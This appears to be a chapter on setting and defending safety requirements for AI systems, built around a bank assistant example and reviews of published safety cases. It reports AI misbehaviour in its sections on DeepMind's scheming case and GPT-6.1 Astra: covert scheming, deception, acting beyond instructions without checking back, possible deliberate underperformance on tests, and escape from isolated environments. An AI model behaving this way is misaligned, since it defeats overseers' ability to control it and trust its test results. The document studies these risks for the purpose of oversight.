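Published examples of complete records for machine learning are rare. Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues describe one for a system that keeps a car in its lane on a motorway, and present it as the first detailed case study. They start with the requirement that the car stay within a safe area, with a failure probability below one in 100 million per hour. From this they derive a limit for the software that estimates the car's position: its error may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 camera images in a row. They then derive requirements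 for the model that detects lane markings, including that it find more than 91% of real markings and that more than 99.5% of the markings it reports be real.

Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues reference the reasoning behind every link in their record, so a reader can find the weak ones. Under one cautious calculation, the model must be right at least 97.3% of the time, but the final requirement is only 88.9%, which allows about four times as many errors. They explain that they balanced the stricter figure against other protections in the car and the results of offline tests, but they leave the full derivation to a later paper. An approver should ask about steps like this, where the final requirement is much weaker than the calculated one.

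In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues found 74 claims in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the document in which the company describes the system's tests and safeguards. They traced these claims to 22 requirements, which they had to infer because the card rarely states any.

The evidence was very uneven. Twenty-nine claims supported the requirement on biological and chemical risks, while only one supported "GPT-5 shall be fair". Another requirement, on users' emotional dependence on the model, described an intention to do research and set no measurable limit on the model's behaviour. Several others required only that GPT-5 do better than earlier models, for example by inventing fewer facts. A tester can check that, but a model that improves on a poor one may still be unsafe.

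Khuu and colleagues wrote these requirements themselves, so some of the vagueness may come from them. OpenAI may have stricter internal requirements, but people outside the company would still have to judge the model without them.

### Safety cases

A traceability record links risks to results, but someone still has to argue that the results are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the aviation, car and healthcare industries have since adopted them.

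The bank's main claim might be that the assistant is safe enough to answer logged-in customers' questions, in English, about their own accounts and the bank's loans. The team divides this into smaller claims, such as one for each hazard, and supports them with test results and design decisions. It also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. The 4,750 test requests, for instance, are weak evidence about fraud unless they resemble what fraudsters send. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn the conclusion.

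Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI focus too much on tests at the time of release. Engineers make an aircraft safe by reducing its risks throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. The bank's safety case should likewise include its decision to have the account system check every request for a customer's records, because this check protects customers even where the tests missed something.

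They also consider setting safety requirements to be among the hardest parts of a safety case for advanced AI. In established industries, engineers can derive requirements from recognised standards, such as ISO 26262 for car electronics. Advanced AI has no equivalent yet. The bank has the same difficulty with its assistant, since no banking standard sets a permitted miss rate. Requirements for the loan model are easier to set because credit law at least specifies what applicants must receive.

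The British safety-law principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" can partly substitute for a missing pass mark. It requires an organisation to keep reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a low-cost change would cut the assistant's harmful answers from 5 a month to 2 or 3, the bank should make it even though the assistant has already passed. The principle is a good supplement to a pass mark but a poor replacement for one, since people facing a deadline can easily convince themselves that the next improvement costs too much.

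### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The argument relied on tests of the model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation. Six outside reviewers spent a combined four months or so of working time on the safety case over a three-month period. They published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

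They found that DeepMind described its tests in detail without linking them to specific safety requirements or to a required level of confidence. The case also set no numerical targets for reducing risk, so nobody could determine how good the evidence had to be. The bank would be in the same position if it knew that its assistant had failed one request in 4,750 but had never set a limit on failures.

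DeepMind's case also didn't define how much harm counted as "severe", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. It didn't specify whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools, memory and permissions the model would have in use. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

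The reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research. They had little contact with the company, which may hold further analysis. They deliberately set out to show that the system was not safe, because people who write safety cases tend to look for confirmation. They praised DeepMind's unusual openness about its reasoning and attributed the gaps to the state of the whole field.

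Some researchers doubt that safety cases are worth the effort. Feakins and colleagues discuss Greenblatt's objection that the format harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They accept that a badly made safety case can be a bureaucratic exercise, but reply that making a good one involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The DeepMind review partly supports both sides. DeepMind's safety case had serious gaps, but outsiders could find them because DeepMind had written down its argument.

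In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so it doesn't present its current documents as meeting that standard.

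### GPT-6.1 Astra

Also on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems work, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards.

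The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence is useful to a customer who wants a long task finished, so a company that measured only completed tasks might have seen the model as an improvement.

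This is an example of OpenAI holding back a commercially important product because it missed a safety standard. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's requirements are good. Outsiders can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was, how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had fixed the standard before it saw the results. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

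### Pressure to lower the pass mark

Suppose the assistant's first test, with three failures in 4,750 requests, comes three weeks before launch. The bank has already paid for advertising. The product owner points out that three failures are a miss rate of 0.06%, below the 0.1% limit, and asks the approver to allow the launch.

The arithmetic is correct, but the requirement was to *show* a rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. After three failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.16%, or 8 harmful answers a month. The product owner is in effect proposing to drop the confidence level, and an approver who doesn't know statistics may not notice.

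The best protection is for the bank to record the pass mark, and its reasons for choosing it, before the first test. The record should also include every attempt. An assistant whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing any one test, but up to about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. If the team reports only the successful attempt, the approver will think the evidence is stronger than it is.

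The testers should be independent, meaning they don't report to the product owner or receive a bonus for the launch. They should choose the hidden requests and send their results directly to the approver. Independent testing takes time, so the bank has to plan for it at the design stage. The DeepMind review needed about four person-months for a single round of comments, which is far too much to fit into the last three weeks.

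Sometimes the bank will have a good reason to release a system that has failed a requirement. It should then use a waiver, a written decision that leaves the pass mark unchanged and permits a specific exception. A waiver for the assistant might read:

> The assistant may open to a random 5% of customers for 60 days, although it failed three times in a test that allowed one failure. Staff will read every conversation that the classifier flags. The head of risk accepts the remaining risk. The waiver ends on day 60 unless the assistant has passed a new test.

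At 5% of normal traffic, the assistant would receive about 250 disallowed requests a month. Even at a miss rate of 0.16%, it would give a harmful answer only about once every two and a half months. The limited trial therefore reduces the harm as well as documenting it, though fraudsters who hear about the trial may try harder than usual to get access.

Some requirements should never be waived. Nobody at the bank can waive an applicant's legal right to be told the true reasons for a decision, and the bank shouldn't knowingly release an assistant that shows customers each other's transactions. The bank should also count its waivers. If it has renewed the same one three times, either the requirement is unrealistic or the bank doesn't intend to meet it, and the policymaker should decide which.

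Competition is another common argument for a lower standard. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Publishing the condition in advance is better than improvising an excuse later, but it still lets the least careful company influence everyone else's limits. At the bank, a rival's launch doesn't change how much harm a forged payslip does, so it isn't a valid reason for a waiver.

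### What reopens a requirement

A passing result applies to one version of a system, for particular users and purposes. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state the conditions under which it stops being valid. DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover a model's immediate successors for four months, but it didn't tie that period to anything measurable, such as a change in the model's abilities.

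The bank could use these triggers:

| Change | Example | What the bank reopens |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The vendor replaces the assistant's language model | Every test of the assistant, and the error rates of any automated judge |
| New tools or data | The assistant can now change repayment dates | The hazard analysis, the risk tier and the stopping requirements |
| New users | The bank offers the assistant to 16-year-olds | The list of disallowed requests and the mix of test cases |
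| Incident | A landlord reports a payslip forged with the assistant's help | The control that failed and every requirement that depends on it |
| Change of law | The 2026 amendments to American credit rules | Each requirement whose record cites the amended rule |

New users are the easiest trigger to miss, because the engineers may not have changed anything. A teenager might ask about gambling or hiding money from a parent, and the bank's testers may never have tested such requests while posing as a child.

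The bank also needs a threshold for incidents that are minor on their own. At the 0.1% limit, the assistant would give 10 or more harmful answers in only about 3% of months, so 10 in a month is a reasonable signal that the miss rate has risen. But staff will find only some of the harmful answers. If they typically find half, the threshold should be about 6.

Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues argue that even a single reproducible failure during validation invalidates the earlier assumptions and means the team has to go through the safety process again. They point out that a model with a blind spot may fail every time it meets a certain kind of input, so an average failure rate offers no protection. This rule would be too strict for a language model, since attackers can nearly always find some wording that works repeatedly. The bank could reserve the full process for failures that expose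 customers' data or that many people could easily copy.

After a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI changed requirements that apply well before release. The incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved network controls and monitoring and tightened its alignment thresholds. It held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set higher standards for their safety and security, and restarted a large one on 28 August. If a bank learns that one of its controls doesn't work, it should similarly look for every other requirement that relies on that control.

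Finally, each requirement should have a review date even if nothing seems to have changed, because fraudsters adopt new methods without warning and a vendor may not announce a small update.

### Models from a vendor

A bank that rents its language model remains responsible for the assistant, but it can't inspect or control everything that affects the test results.

An organization deploying a vendor's model can test how the complete assistant behaves. The vendor's results are a poor substitute because they usually describe the model by itself or in the vendor's products. The language model is only one of eleven components that Barrett and colleagues list as important in a deployed system. The others include its memory, tools, access rules, monitors and human reviewers.

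Other things the bank can get only by contract, and it should negotiate them before it builds anything around the model:

- notice of at least 60 days before the model changes, and use of the old version until the bank has repeated its tests
- permission to send disallowed requests during testing, which the vendor might otherwise treat as abuse
- prompt notice of safety incidents that other customers have had with the same model
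- the vendor's safety results for the exact version on sale, with the pass marks and the date on which the vendor set them
- help with questions from supervisors and courts.

A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get all of these terms. It should then record any missing term as a risk and restrict the assistant accordingly. If the vendor won't promise notice of updates, for example, the bank can run a few hundred test requests every night. These would detect a sudden, serious deterioration, but they couldn't show that the miss rate was still below 0.1%.

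Some facts will remain unknown whatever the contract requires. The bank can't verify what was in the training data, and Khuu and colleagues found that the GPT-5 system card revealed little about how OpenAI had prepared the training data for that model. The bank also can't be sure that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers. Barrett and colleagues similarly noted that DeepMind's tests offered no proof that the tested model hadn't deliberately underperformed.

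The vendor's plans can change too. A bank that had designed its assistant around GPT-6.1 Astra would have found out a few days before October that it needed a different model. It's therefore sensible to keep the policy, test requests, filters and access checks separate from any one vendor's product.
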